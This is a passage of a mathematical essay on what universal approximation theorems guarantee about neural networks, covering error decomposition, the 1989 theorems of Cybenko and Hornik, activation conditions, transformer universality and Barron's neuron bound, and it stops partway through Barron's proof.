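# What universal approximation theorems do and do not guarantee about learned functions

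## Four ways a trained network can differ from the function its makers wanted

A universal approximation theorem guarantees that, for every function in a broad class and every tolerance, a family of neural networks contains a member within that tolerance of the function. The best-known of these theorems date from 1989. Sutherland (2025), in the lecture notes *Universal Approximation*, remarks that people invoke them "in somewhat mystical ways", as if they showed that neural networks can do anything.

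The theorems are about which networks exist. Training still has to find one of them from a limited set of examples, and the examples have to describe what people wanted. A trained network can go wrong at each of these points, so each kind of failure needs its own name.

### Networks, losses and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers in it. The simplest kind that matters here has one hidden layer. It takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a picture, say), and computes

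f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Each of the m terms is one neuron. Neuron j multiplies each of the d inputs by the matching number in its own list wⱼ, adds up the products and bⱼ, and applies σ, a fixed function of one variable called the activation function. The network then multiplies each neuron's value by its aⱼ and adds up the results. Two common choices of σ are the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1, and the ReLU, max(0, t), which is flat for negative t and then rises in a straight line. The graph of σ must bend somewhere. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that if σ leaves its input unchanged, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula plus a constant, however many layers it has.

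The number of neurons in a layer is its width. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer into the next, and the number of layers is the depth. Authors count layers differently. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes the output layer, so the formula above has depth 2. By that paper's count of parameters, a network with 784 inputs and width 1,000 has 786,001 adjustable numbers at depth 2 and about 8.8 million at depth 10. These numbers are usually called "weights" for short.

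People set the weights using a training set of n inputs, each with a label, which is the output that a person, an instrument or another program has assigned to it. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the label. For numerical labels the standard choice is the squared loss, (prediction − label)². The sample loss is the average loss over the n training examples. The expected loss is the average over new examples from the same source and, unlike the sample loss, can't be computed directly, only estimated.

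Gradient descent is the standard way to lower the sample loss. It starts from random weights, works out how the sample loss would change with a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that helps:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the sample loss),

where η is a small step size. It repeats this many times. The stochastic version uses one example, or a small batch, at each step instead of all n.

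### Worst-case error and average error

"Within a tolerance" needs a way to measure how far apart two functions are, and the choice matters more than it may seem. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, works with two. The worst-case error is the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| anywhere in a bounded region of inputs. The average error depends on how often each input turns up. Write μ for the input distribution, meaning the probabilities with which inputs occur in training. Then

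‖f − g‖ = the square root of the average of (f(x) − g(x))² when x follows μ.

If the worst-case error over all the inputs that μ can produce is small, the average error is small too, but a small average error doesn't guarantee a small worst-case error. For example, suppose a function equals 0 for negative x and jumps to 1 for positive x. Hornik notes that every continuous function differs from it by at least 1/2 somewhere near the jump. But a steep ramp from 0 to 1 differs from it only on a short interval, so the average error goes to zero as the ramp gets steeper.

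The same thing happens with smoother targets. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 points of a wiggly function of one variable. The network's average absolute error was 0.0028, but its worst error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as large, in a region too small to affect the average much.

### Five functions and the gaps between them

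Between what people want and what they get lie three other functions, which nobody usually writes down. The letters in this table are initials.

| | Function | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| I | intended function | the input-output rule that the makers want the system to follow |
| T | training target | the function with the lowest expected loss on the labels actually used, over all functions whatever |
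| B | best in the family | the function with the lowest expected loss among those the network can represent |
| S | sample minimiser | the function in the family with the lowest loss on the training set |
| L | learned function | what the network computes when training stops |

The distance from one point to another is never more than the length of a detour through other points. This is the triangle inequality, and it holds for the average distance between functions just as it does on a map. Going from L to I by way of S, B and T gives

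‖L − I‖ ≤ ‖L − S‖ + ‖S − B‖ + ‖B − T‖ + ‖T − I‖.

In order, the terms on the right are the optimisation error, the estimation error, the approximation error and the specification error.

The optimisation error arises because gradient descent stops short of the lowest possible sample loss. People sometimes accept this error deliberately. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compared several methods for training models simpler than neural networks, with computing time fixed. The stochastic methods were the worst at minimising the sample loss but gave the best predictions, because they used the time saved to process more examples.

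The estimation error comes from having only n examples. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) repeats an old illustration. A high-degree polynomial that passes exactly through evenly spaced points on the curve 1/(1 + 25x²) can swing far from the curve between them, even though its loss on the sample is zero.

The approximation error belongs to the family of networks alone. It would remain with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. With squared loss, the expected loss of any function exceeds that of T by exactly the squared distance between the two, so B is simply the nearest function to T that the network can represent. (If the family only comes ever closer to a lowest value without reaching it, any member close enough will serve as B.)

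The specification error does not depend on the network, because T is defined only by the inputs, the labels and the loss. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) separates two ways in which labels can mislead. The recorded label may differ from the one people meant to record, for instance through faulty measurement. Or the label may be recorded perfectly but still not be the quantity people care about. The second problem arises in an example from *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), in which a car is trained to imitate human drivers, many of whom roll slowly through stop signs. Even accurate data on those drivers would show the wrong behaviour, and more data would only specify that behaviour more precisely.

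I is the least definite of the five functions. "Drive safely and comfortably" is a real aim, but nobody knows how to write it as a formula. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua contrast this with proving a precisely stated theorem, where a sound proof checker tests for exactly what people want and the gap can vanish. In most cases that matter, treating I as one fixed function is a useful idealisation.

A large network usually has many sample minimisers, so S is ambiguous until we choose one. E and colleagues explain that when a network has more weights than examples, the settings that fit the data perfectly form a surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of examples. Some of these settings generalise very poorly, and the details of training determine which one it reaches. When training reaches the lowest sample loss, it makes sense to let S be the function it reached. The optimisation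 error is then zero, and any harm from a bad choice among the minimisers counts as estimation error.

The literature mostly splits the expected loss rather than the distance. Bottou and Bousquet write the amount by which L's expected loss exceeds T's as exactly the sum of three differences, for approximation, estimation and optimisation. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the same equation and add misspecification as a further kind of error, much as the bound above does. They also mistakenly mark all three differences as zero or more, which is true of approximation and estimation but not always of optimisation. S has the lowest loss on the *sample* but not necessarily the lowest expected loss, so a network that stops short of S can have a lower expected loss than S, which makes the optimisation term negative. Stopping training early to get this benefit is common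 practice.

### Errors that cancel

The sum of the four terms is only an upper bound. The errors can partly offset each other, leaving the learned function closer to the intended one than the sum implies.

In an extreme case, the errors cancel completely. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the intended function is I(x) = x, and a systematic mistake makes the labels follow T(x) = x + x² − 1/3. Suppose also that the family contains only straight lines. The specification error is about 0.30. The straight line nearest to T is x itself, so the approximation error is also about 0.30. The bound on the total is about 0.60, but with plenty of data and exact optimisation the true distance is zero, because a straight line cannot reproduce the mistake. If a very wide network replaces the straight lines, the approximation error disappears, but the network learns the mistake and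 the distance to the intended function rises from zero to about 0.30.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version. They wanted to explain an experiment of 2023 in which Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels produced by the much weaker GPT-2, and GPT-4 ended up more accurate than its teacher. In the letters used here, their inequality is

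‖B − I‖² ≤ ‖T − I‖² − ‖B − T‖².

Suppose the family contains the intended function I and is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Let T be the function given by the flawed labels, and B the member of the family nearest to T. Then the squared distance from B to I is at most the squared distance from T to I minus the squared distance from T to B, so whatever part of the flawed labels the family can't fit lowers this bound on the error. To see why, suppose the angle at B between the directions to T and I were less than a right angle. A small step from B towards I would then reach a member of the family closer to T, but B is already the nearest. The angle is therefore at least a right angle, and the inequality follows from the law of cosines. Networks of fixed width generally don't form a convex family, but convexity does hold when people retrain only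 the last layer of a network, which is a common way to adapt one.

Too little data can have the same effect as too restrictive a family of functions. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a linear student model that learns from a linear teacher's predictions, with both trained to the end under the same rule. The student outperforms the teacher when it has an intermediate number of teacher-labelled examples, because it misses the signal with too few and inherits the teacher's noise with too many.

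Early stopping can also help. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyzes networks whose hidden neurons are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. A student that stops training at the right time has learned the target but not yet the teacher's noise. If part of the target lies beyond what the teacher could represent, however, no stopping time improves the error by more than a constant factor.

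Cancellation of this kind does happen, but it is hard to rely on. How much stiffness, data or training helps depends on the target and on the mistakes in the labels, and people who knew those mistakes exactly could just correct the labels.

### Inputs from another distribution

Every distance in the bound is an average under μ, the distribution of the training inputs, so the bound alone doesn't limit the error under ν, the different distribution that inputs follow in use. If no input is more than C times as likely under ν as under μ, the average error grows by a factor of at most √C. If ν produces inputs that μ never does, the bound doesn't limit the error on them. Even T is undetermined on those inputs, because changing its values there doesn't change the expected loss.

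Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a cow detector trained and tested on cows in grassy fields. The detector may rely on the grass and then fail on a cow standing on sand. They also describe two driving models. The first is slightly better than the second at predicting human steering on wide roads but far worse at avoiding rare hazards. It can have the lower loss under μ, where hazards hardly ever occur, but has the higher loss under a ν made up of hazards.

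### What an approximation theorem contributes

A universal approximation theorem addresses one term of the bound, ‖B − T‖, and guarantees only that this term becomes small as the network grows. For a network of any given size, the approximation error may be large, and the classical theorems do not give the size needed. Sutherland points out that some network closely approximates the next bit that a very smart human would write in reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes, but that network would be enormous. An enormous decision tree could do the same, and people do not consider that a reason to be excited about decision trees.

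Enlarging the network may also increase the estimation error. In the textbook account, which Sutherland follows, as do Bottou and Bousquet, a larger family of functions has a smaller approximation error but a larger estimation error, because more of its members fit the sample by luck. This account needs qualifying for modern networks. Jiao and colleagues review bounds on the estimation error that depend on the magnitude of the weights rather than their number, and these can stay useful when the network has far more weights than examples.

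The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook entry *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024), drew finer distinctions still. Shalizi's list has eight claims that people might have in mind when they speak of a network being able to learn a function. Paraphrased, they run:

1. The family contains the function exactly.
2. The family contains functions as close to it as anyone likes.
3. When the function really does describe the data, it has a lower expected loss than anything else in the family.
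4. When nothing in the family attains the lowest expected loss, functions whose expected loss approaches that lowest value also approach the true function.
5. As the data grow, the functions that minimise the sample loss converge to the true function.
6. Some algorithm produces estimates that converge to it.
7. Some algorithm with a feasible running time does so.
8. Gradient descent, or whichever method nearly everyone uses, does so.

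Universal approximation theorems establish claim 2. Claims 3 and 4 add probability and a loss function, claim 5 adds finite data, and claim 6 is the first to involve computation. Throughout, the "true function" means the function behind the labels, so the list covers the errors from approximation to optimisation but not the specification error.

Minimising the sample loss exactly is NP-hard in general even for a single ReLU neuron with squared loss, as Sutherland notes, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Claim 5 can therefore hold without claim 7. Claim 5 also concerns a limit, and getting close to that limit can take a huge number of sample points. Berner and colleagues considered functions that small ReLU networks compute exactly, so claim 1 holds for all of them. They proved that any method able to recover every such function from sample points, to a worst-case error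 of 1/1024, needs a number of points that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For 15 inputs, seven layers and weights no larger than 2, that number exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Achieving a small average error takes far fewer points.

Claim 8 can be proved in some settings. Jiao and colleagues present theorems that control approximation, estimation and optimisation errors together. The theorems apply to a network made of many small networks side by side, trained with a form of gradient descent that keeps the weights within set limits. They say that extending such guarantees beyond these special architectures and training constraints is still an open problem.

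## The 1989 theorems on networks with one hidden layer

In the mid-1980s nobody knew whether neural networks satisfied even the second claim on Shalizi's list, that the family contains functions arbitrarily close to the true one. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 that networks without a hidden layer can represent only a narrow class of functions. Networks with hidden layers had since done well in applications. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, asked whether these successes were "merely flukes" that came from selective reporting and well-chosen problems.

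Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, proved that one hidden layer is enough to approximate almost any function. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, independently proved a similar theorem by a very different method, and Ken-ichi Funahashi published a third version that year.

### Cybenko's theorem

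Cybenko's inputs are lists of d numbers between 0 and 1, which together make up the d-dimensional unit cube. The activation σ can be any continuous function that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. It doesn't have to rise all the way. The theorem is:

*For every continuous function g on the cube and every tolerance ε > 0, there are a width m and weights aⱼ, wⱼ and bⱼ for which the network f satisfies |f(x) − g(x)| < ε at every x in the cube.*

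The width is chosen after the function and the tolerance, and may depend on both. With ordinary activations, no single width works for all functions. For example, suppose the network has one input and uses the threshold activation, which is 1 when t ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The output of m such neurons can change at no more than m points, so it is constant on each of at most m + 1 intervals. If g swings between −1 and 1 more than m times, it reaches both values within one of those intervals, and the network's error is at least 1 somewhere in it.

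The tolerance also has to be greater than zero. Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that sums and compositions of one-variable functions can reproduce any continuous function of several variables exactly, but some of those one-variable functions depend on the target function. Cybenko fixes σ in advance, and his theorem guarantees only an approximation.

### Why the theorem is true

The proof assumes that some continuous function is not reachable and derives a contradiction. A function is reachable if networks with one hidden layer and activation σ can approximate it as closely as desired, given enough hidden units. Two such networks can be combined into a wider one that outputs their sum, and multiplying a network's output weights by a constant multiplies its output by the same constant. Sums and constant multiples of reachable functions are therefore reachable. Geometrically, the reachable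 functions form a flat subspace through the origin, and the proof must show that this subspace is the whole space of continuous functions.

Suppose networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate every continuous function. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, there is then a linear measurement that gives zero for every function the networks can approximate, but not for every continuous function. Similarly, in three-dimensional space, measuring how far a vector extends perpendicular to a plane through the origin gives zero for every vector in the plane and a non-zero number for every vector outside it.

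The Riesz representation theorem then describes this measurement. There is a fixed pattern of weight over the cube, positive in some places and negative in others, and the measurement of a function h is the total of h(x) times the weight at x. Mathematicians call the pattern a signed measure, here ρ, and write the total as ∫h(x) dρ(x). Since a single neuron is already a network, its total has to be zero:

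∫σ(w·x + b) dρ(x) = 0 for every w and b.

So if the networks cannot approximate some function, there is a non-zero pattern of weight under which every possible neuron has a weighted total of zero. Cybenko calls an activation discriminatory if no such pattern exists. The remaining step is to show that sigmoidal activations are discriminatory.

Multiplying w and b by a very large number makes the neuron so steep that it is almost exactly 1 on one side of the plane w·x + b = 0 and almost exactly 0 on the other, so the total weight on the first side must be zero. (The weight on the plane itself is also zero, because shifting the neuron slightly changes its value there.) This holds for every plane, so subtracting the totals for two parallel planes shows that the slab between them also has total weight zero. A wave such as cos(w·x) varies in only one direction and is nearly constant on thin enough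 slabs across that direction, so its weighted total is zero too. The totals for all such sine and cosine waves make up the Fourier transform of ρ, and a pattern whose Fourier transform is zero everywhere is itself zero. That contradicts the assumption, so every continuous function is reachable.

The argument proves by contradiction that the network exists, but it does not give the network's weights or even its width.

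### A network built by hand

For functions of one input, there is also a simple, explicit construction. Telgarsky (2023), in *Deep learning theory*, sums it up as "grid the space and stack bricks", and Sutherland gives the same proof. Suppose g is defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and its slope always lies between −M and M. The construction places one threshold neuron at each of the points 0, ε/M, 2ε/M and so on. The neuron at 0 contributes g(0). Every other neuron switches on when x reaches its point and adds the difference between g there and g at the previous point. The contributions add up to the value of g at the last point x has reached. That point is at most ε/M from x, so the network's output differs from g(x) by at most ε. The network needs M/ε neurons, rounded up.

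The function sin(2πx) makes one full wave between 0 and 1, and its steepest slope is 2π. For a tolerance of 0.01, the construction uses 2π/0.01 ≈ 628.3 neurons, rounded up to 629, with steps about 0.0016 apart. It uses more steps than it needs near the top and bottom of the wave, where the function barely changes. Sutherland notes that the network needs a new step only when the function has changed by the tolerance. The wave goes up by 1, down by 2 and up by 1, a total of 4, so about 400 steps are enough.

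Replacing the thresholds with steep sigmoids adds a little error but brings the construction under Cybenko's theorem. The sigmoids must be very steep, with input weights of about 5,800 to climb from 1% to 99% of their height within one gap.

With d > 1 inputs, the intervals become cells of a grid. Telgarsky uses two hidden layers of ReLUs to detect whether x lies in a given cell. For each coordinate, four ReLUs form a plateau that equals 1 inside the cell's range and drops to 0 just outside it. Another ReLU adds the d plateaus and subtracts d − 1, which gives 1 when all the coordinates are in range and 0 when any is clearly out of range. Each cell therefore uses 4d + 1 ReLUs. The sloping edges of the plateaus cause errors in thin strips between cells, so this version bounds only the average error.

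The main problem with this construction is the number of cells it needs. Ten cells per side makes 10 cells in one dimension, 100 in two and 10¹⁰ in ten. At 41 ReLUs per cell, the ten-dimensional network has about 4 × 10¹¹ ReLUs, even though cells 0.1 wide are still coarse. Each small colour photograph in CIFAR, a standard collection of test images, has 3,072 numbers, so the same grid would need 10³⁰⁷² cells. Telgarsky calls the construction "irrelevant in practice" for this reason.

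A cleverer construction doesn't help much if it has to work for every continuous function. Suppose each of the 10¹⁰ cells contains a small bump of height 0.05, pointing either up or down. There are 2 to the power 10¹⁰ ways to choose the directions. Any two of the resulting functions differ by 0.1 at the middle of some cell, so no network can be within less than 0.05 of both. Each function therefore needs its own setting of the weights, and if every weight takes 32 bits, the network must have at least 300 million weights. With 20 inputs, it must have at least 3 × 10¹⁸. The same bound applies to polynomials, decision trees and every other family with finitely many stored numbers.

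Cybenko wrote in the paper's closing section that its results show only that an approximating network exists, and that the important remaining questions are how many neurons a given accuracy requires and which properties of the function determine that number. Cybenko suspected that "the overwhelming majority of approximation problems will require astronomical numbers of terms".

That suspicion is right for arbitrary functions, but people rarely want to approximate one. Barron's 1993 bound covers a narrower class of functions, for which far fewer neurons are enough. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, measure difficulty by the number of elementary operations needed to compute a function. They prove that a network can imitate such a computation operation by operation, and they bound the network's size in terms of the size of the original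 computation. One of their examples is the function that takes the lengths of the roads between k towns and returns the shortest distance between each pair. Bounds that use only the smoothness of this function give a network whose size grows like (1/ε) to a power proportional to k². For fixed k, the size of a network that imitates a standard route-finding algorithm grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

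### Functions with jumps, and inputs that are not evenly spread

Cybenko's main theorem doesn't directly cover classification, where the output jumps from one category to another at a boundary. A continuous network can't reproduce a jump exactly, so it will misclassify some points near the boundary. Cybenko proves that these points can occupy an arbitrarily small share of the cube's volume, but notes that this result doesn't guarantee where they are. For a single region that includes its own boundary, a slightly different argument confines the errors to points just outside the region.

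Volume can be a poor guide to how much an error matters, because a thousandth of the cube may contain most of the inputs that occur. Hornik and colleagues replace volume with an arbitrary input distribution μ. They approximate measurable functions, including functions with jumps and, in their view, virtually every function relevant in applications. Their activation can be any squashing function, meaning one that never decreases and goes from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right, with jumps allowed. For every such activation, distribution μ, measurable function g and ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer differs from g by more than ε with probability less than ε under μ.

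This guarantee limits how often the network is badly wrong, but not how large its errors are in those cases. The network is chosen for μ, so the guarantee does not extend to a different distribution ν. The paper also covers the average error when the inputs are bounded, as well as networks with several outputs or several hidden layers. It shows that a network with n hidden neurons can fit any n points exactly, which matters later for networks trained on random labels.

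Their proof uses the Stone–Weierstrass theorem instead of Hahn–Banach. The theorem implies that a family of continuous functions on a closed, bounded region is universal if sums, multiples and products of its members stay in the family, the members aren't all zero at any point, and for any two points some member takes different values at them. Telgarsky and Sutherland both give a short version of the proof for the exponential activation. Since eᵘ × eᵛ = eᵘ⁺ᵛ, the product of two exponential neurons is another exponential neuron, so the product of two exponential networks is also an exponential network. The other conditions are easy to check. Each exponential neuron is a function of one variable, which a sum of sigmoid neurons can approximate, so sigmoid networks are universal too.

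### Which activations work

Two years later, Hornik showed that the activation doesn't need a squashing shape. Networks with any bounded, non-constant activation can make the average error under any μ arbitrarily small. If the activation is also continuous, they can do the same for the worst-case error on a bounded, closed region. Hornik's proof follows Cybenko's up to the last step, where he shows that every bounded, non-constant function is discriminatory. A sine wave or a single bump therefore works as well as a sigmoid. The ReLU isn't bounded, but the difference of two ReLUs, max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1), is a ramp that levels off at 1, so ReLU networks are universal too.

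Hornik concluded that the potential for universality comes from the layered architecture, not from the choice of activation function. He added that this doesn't mean all activation functions will perform equally well on particular learning problems.

Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, showed that networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. The theorem allows the activation to have jumps, as long as it is continuous elsewhere and bounded on every bounded interval.

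A network with one hidden layer and a polynomial activation σ cannot approximate every continuous function arbitrarily well. If σ has degree k, then σ(w·x + b) is a polynomial of degree at most k, and so is any weighted sum of such terms. With σ(t) = t², for example, any number of neurons gives a polynomial of degree at most 2, and every such polynomial differs from x³ by at least 1/4 somewhere between −1 and 1.

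For the other half, suppose first that σ is smooth. Neurons with nearly equal weights can be subtracted from each other to produce powers of x. When h is small,

[σ(hx + b) − 2σ(b) + σ(−hx + b)] / h² ≈ σ″(b) x²,

where σ″ is the second derivative. The left side is a network with three neurons, one of which ignores its input. Similar combinations produce x³, x⁴ and so on, provided that the matching derivative of σ is non-zero somewhere. If σ isn't a polynomial, none of its derivatives is zero everywhere, so every power is reachable and hence every polynomial. A nineteenth-century theorem of Karl Weierstrass then completes the argument, because polynomials come as close as anyone likes to every continuous function on a bounded, closed interval. Leshno and colleagues deal with activations that aren't smooth by averaging shifted copies of them, which smooths them out. They reach functions of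 several inputs by adding up functions that each vary in only one direction.

With the sigmoid, b = −1.317 and h = 0.01, the recipe gives three neurons that, in exact arithmetic, match x² between −1 and 1 to within 0.00001. But the output weights are about 104,000, 104,000 and −208,000, so the network computes a number no larger than 1 as the difference of numbers in the tens of thousands.

The constant bⱼ inside each neuron also matters. Leshno and colleagues give the example of σ(t) = sin t. Without the constants, every neuron sin(wx) is an odd function, meaning that changing the sign of x changes the sign of the output. Sums of odd functions are odd, so these networks can't approximate cos x on an interval around zero. The sigmoid has a similar problem, since it is an odd function plus 1/2. Sutherland's statement of the theorem for sigmoidal networks mistakenly leaves out the constants.

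Leshno and colleagues also remark that some continuous activations are so intricate that a single neuron can approximate any continuous function on an interval if its three parameters are chosen correctly. The digits of those parameters then encode all the complexity of the target function. The number of neurons is therefore a sensible measure of a network's size only when the activation is simple and the weights have limited precision.

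### Deep networks, transformers and computer arithmetic

The theorems so far keep the depth fixed and let the width grow, but later work did the reverse. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) reviews these later results, including one showing that ReLU networks with d inputs and only d + 1 neurons per layer can approximate every continuous function with a single output if the number of layers is unlimited.

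Depth also changes which activations work. Two layers with the activation t² can multiply, because xy = [(x + y)² − x² − y²]/2. Repeated multiplication and addition give every polynomial, so a deep network can be universal with an activation that fails in a shallow one. In 2026, Kratsios and colleagues proved a general criterion for feedforward models that can apply their operations in parallel. Such a model is universal if and only if at least one of its operations is not affine (a linear formula plus a constant). The operations must also be "tame", a technical condition that rules out endless oscillation, such as a sine wave over the whole number line. The theorem covers attention and layer normalisation, two standard parts of a transformer. It doesn't automatically cover convolutional networks, which reuse weights in a fixed pattern that restricts what they can compute.

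Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, take a sequence of tokens, such as words or pieces of words, and represent each one as a list of d numbers. Attention layers let each token take in information from the others, and feed-forward layers then process every token separately with the same weights. Yun and colleagues prove that such a network can be universal if the depth may grow, even when its layers have only two attention heads of size 1 and four hidden neurons. This isn't obvious, because the network reuses its weights at every position and each attention step compares tokens only in pairs.

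The main step in the proof is to show that attention can give each token a value that depends on the whole sequence. The word "I" starts with the same numbers in "I am happy" and "I am Bob", so the network can treat the two differently only if attention gives them different values. Once every token in every context has its own value, the feed-forward layers can map each value to the desired output. The network also needs position information, because without it, rearranging the input tokens would just rearrange the outputs in the same way.

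The result concerns average error, and its proof again uses a grid. If the grid spacing is δ and each token has d numbers, the attention part uses δ⁻ᵈ + 1 layers. With δ = 0.1 and d = 10, that is more than ten billion layers. Yun and colleagues leave out layer normalisation. *A unified framework for establishing the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* (2025) also leaves it out, and gives conditions that apply to many kinds of attention.

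All of these theorems assume exact real numbers, but computers round. When the three-neuron network for x² runs in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, rounding alone can cause errors of around 0.001, a hundred times the formula's error bound. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves that networks remain universal in rounded arithmetic. For any target function, rounded to the numbers that the computer can store, some network reproduces exactly how the target maps sets of inputs to sets of outputs. A construction designed for exact arithmetic may still fail on a real machine.

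### Polynomials are universal too

Weierstrass proved a century before Cybenko that polynomials are universal in the same sense as neural networks. Sums of sine and cosine waves are also universal, and Cybenko describes the network formula as a generalisation of them. In both cases, the theorem guarantees that a close approximation exists for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region, but it does not provide that approximation.

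A method can fail to find a good approximation even when one exists. By Weierstrass's theorem, for any positive tolerance, some polynomial stays within that tolerance of the curve 1/(1 + 25x²) everywhere between −1 and 1. But passing a polynomial through evenly spaced points, as in the previous section, doesn't find such a polynomial.

Universality therefore can't explain why neural networks do better than polynomials on images or text. Hornik and colleagues concluded that the successes of networks were not flukes but reflected "general universal approximation capabilities". Yet earlier in the paper they had dismissed Kolmogorov's theorem because a possibility theorem of that sort "does not and cannot explain the successes achieved in applications". The same objection applies to their own theorem, which rules out one possible reason for networks to fail but doesn't explain why they succeed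 where other universal families don't.

ReLU networks and polynomials differ in how large they must be to approximate particular functions. Telgarsky gives the example of the absolute value |x|, which two ReLUs compute exactly, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), while a polynomial needs a degree proportional to 1/ε to approximate it to within ε. Nearly all neural architectures are universal approximators, and Kratsios and colleagues tell practitioners that "Approximation Is Not the Differentiator". They recommend comparing architectures on other grounds, such as how well they optimise and their inductive bias, meaning which of the many functions that fit the data they favour.

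### The 1989 list of causes of failure

Hornik and colleagues also concluded that, since networks can approximate any measurable function, any lack of success in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. The target, or label, is the output that the network is trained to produce.

Most of this list corresponds to the errors in the previous section. Too few hidden units cause approximation error. Inadequate learning covers both optimisation error and estimation error, because the paper describes learning as estimating the weights from a growing number of examples without overfitting. The lack of a deterministic relation corresponds to none of those errors. If identical inputs come with different labels, no function can predict all of them. With squared loss, the training target T is then the average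 label for each input, so a network can match T perfectly and still miss individual labels.

The list leaves out specification error. Suppose a network is trained to predict the weight of solid steel bars from their length, width and thickness. The bars are all of one grade of steel, which has a fixed density, so the relation is deterministic. But the scale that produced the labels reads 2 kg too high. The network has plenty of neurons and data, and after training its predictions match the labels almost exactly, so every prediction is about 2 kg too high even though none of the three causes is present. The universal approximation theorem still holds, but the function the network approximates is the true weight plus 2 kg.

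Anyone who used the 1989 list to diagnose this failure would train for longer, add neurons or look for missing inputs. None of these would help, and adding neurons can make the failure worse, as in the straight-line example in the previous section.

A fair reading is that Hornik and colleagues measured success by how well a network agrees with the labels on inputs like those in training, and by that measure their inference is sound. But people who use a network usually judge it by whether it does what they wanted, and for them the list of causes is incomplete because it leaves out learning from the wrong labels. "Inadequate learning" could be stretched to include this, but the phrase would then cover almost anything that could go wrong, and the list would no longer help anyone find the cause.

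Later accounts tend to have the same gap. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, warns that the theorems provide no guarantees about efficiency, training or generalisation, but doesn't mention the choice of labels. Bernstein (2024), in *Approximation Theory*, a lecture at MIT, divides machine learning into approximation, optimisation and generalisation, and Telgarsky splits a network's error into the same three parts. This is reasonable for a mathematical theory that starts from a given measure of performance, but the measure isn't always given. Telgarsky, for example, describes in the introduction a program that turns English sentences into pictures, and remarks that it isn't clear how to define good performance for it.

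## Barron's 1993 bound on the number of neurons

Cybenko ended the 1989 paper by asking which properties of a function determine how many neurons a network needs to approximate it. Barron (1993) gave one answer in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. A function made mostly of slow waves can be approximated with few neurons, even when it has many inputs. In this section, as in Barron's papers, n is the number of hidden neurons and N is the number of training examples.

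### The Barron constant

Fourier analysis writes a function as a sum of waves. A wave such as cos(ω·x) varies in only one direction, the direction of the list ω, and the length |ω| measures how fast it varies. The Fourier transform f̂(ω) gives the size and phase of the wave with frequency ω. Barron's constant multiplies each wave's size by its frequency and adds up the results:

C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω.

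For a function made of finitely many waves, the integral is a sum. For example, f(x) = 3 cos(x₁) + 0.5 cos(4x₂) has C = 3 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, however many other inputs the function has. C is never smaller than the function's steepest slope. If only a bounded region of inputs matters, we can choose the function's values outside that region to make C as small as possible.

The theorem is:

*Suppose that all inputs lie in a ball of radius r. For every function f with Barron constant C, every input distribution μ on the ball and every n, some network with one hidden layer of n sigmoid neurons has a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/n.*

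The mean squared error is the square of the average error used so far. With r = 1 and C = 5, the bound is 100/n, so 10,000 neurons are enough for a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of about 0.1. A typical error of 0.01 would take a million neurons. In a note added in proof, Barron replaces 2rC with rC, which cuts both neuron counts to a quarter. The number of inputs d doesn't appear in the bound, but each neuron has d + 2 adjustable numbers, so the total still grows linearly with d.

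The theorem is useful when there are many inputs, but its bound is poor when there are few. For sin(2πx) between 0 and 1, r is 1/2 and C is 2π. Even with the better constant, the theorem guarantees an average error of 0.01 only with about 99,000 neurons. The hand-built network in the previous section used 629 and kept the worst-case error to 0.01. Barron points out that with one input the mean squared error can fall like 1/n² instead of 1/n.

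### A network drawn at random

The proof starts by writing f(x) − f(0) as a weighted average of waves. Barron picks a frequency ω with probability |ω||f̂(ω)|/C and scales the wave to compensate:

(C/|ω|) × [cos(ω·x + θ) − cos θ],

where θ is the wave's phase. Averaged over ω, this is exactly f(x) − f(0). Dividing by |ω| cancels the wave's speed, so every scaled wave has a slope of at most C.

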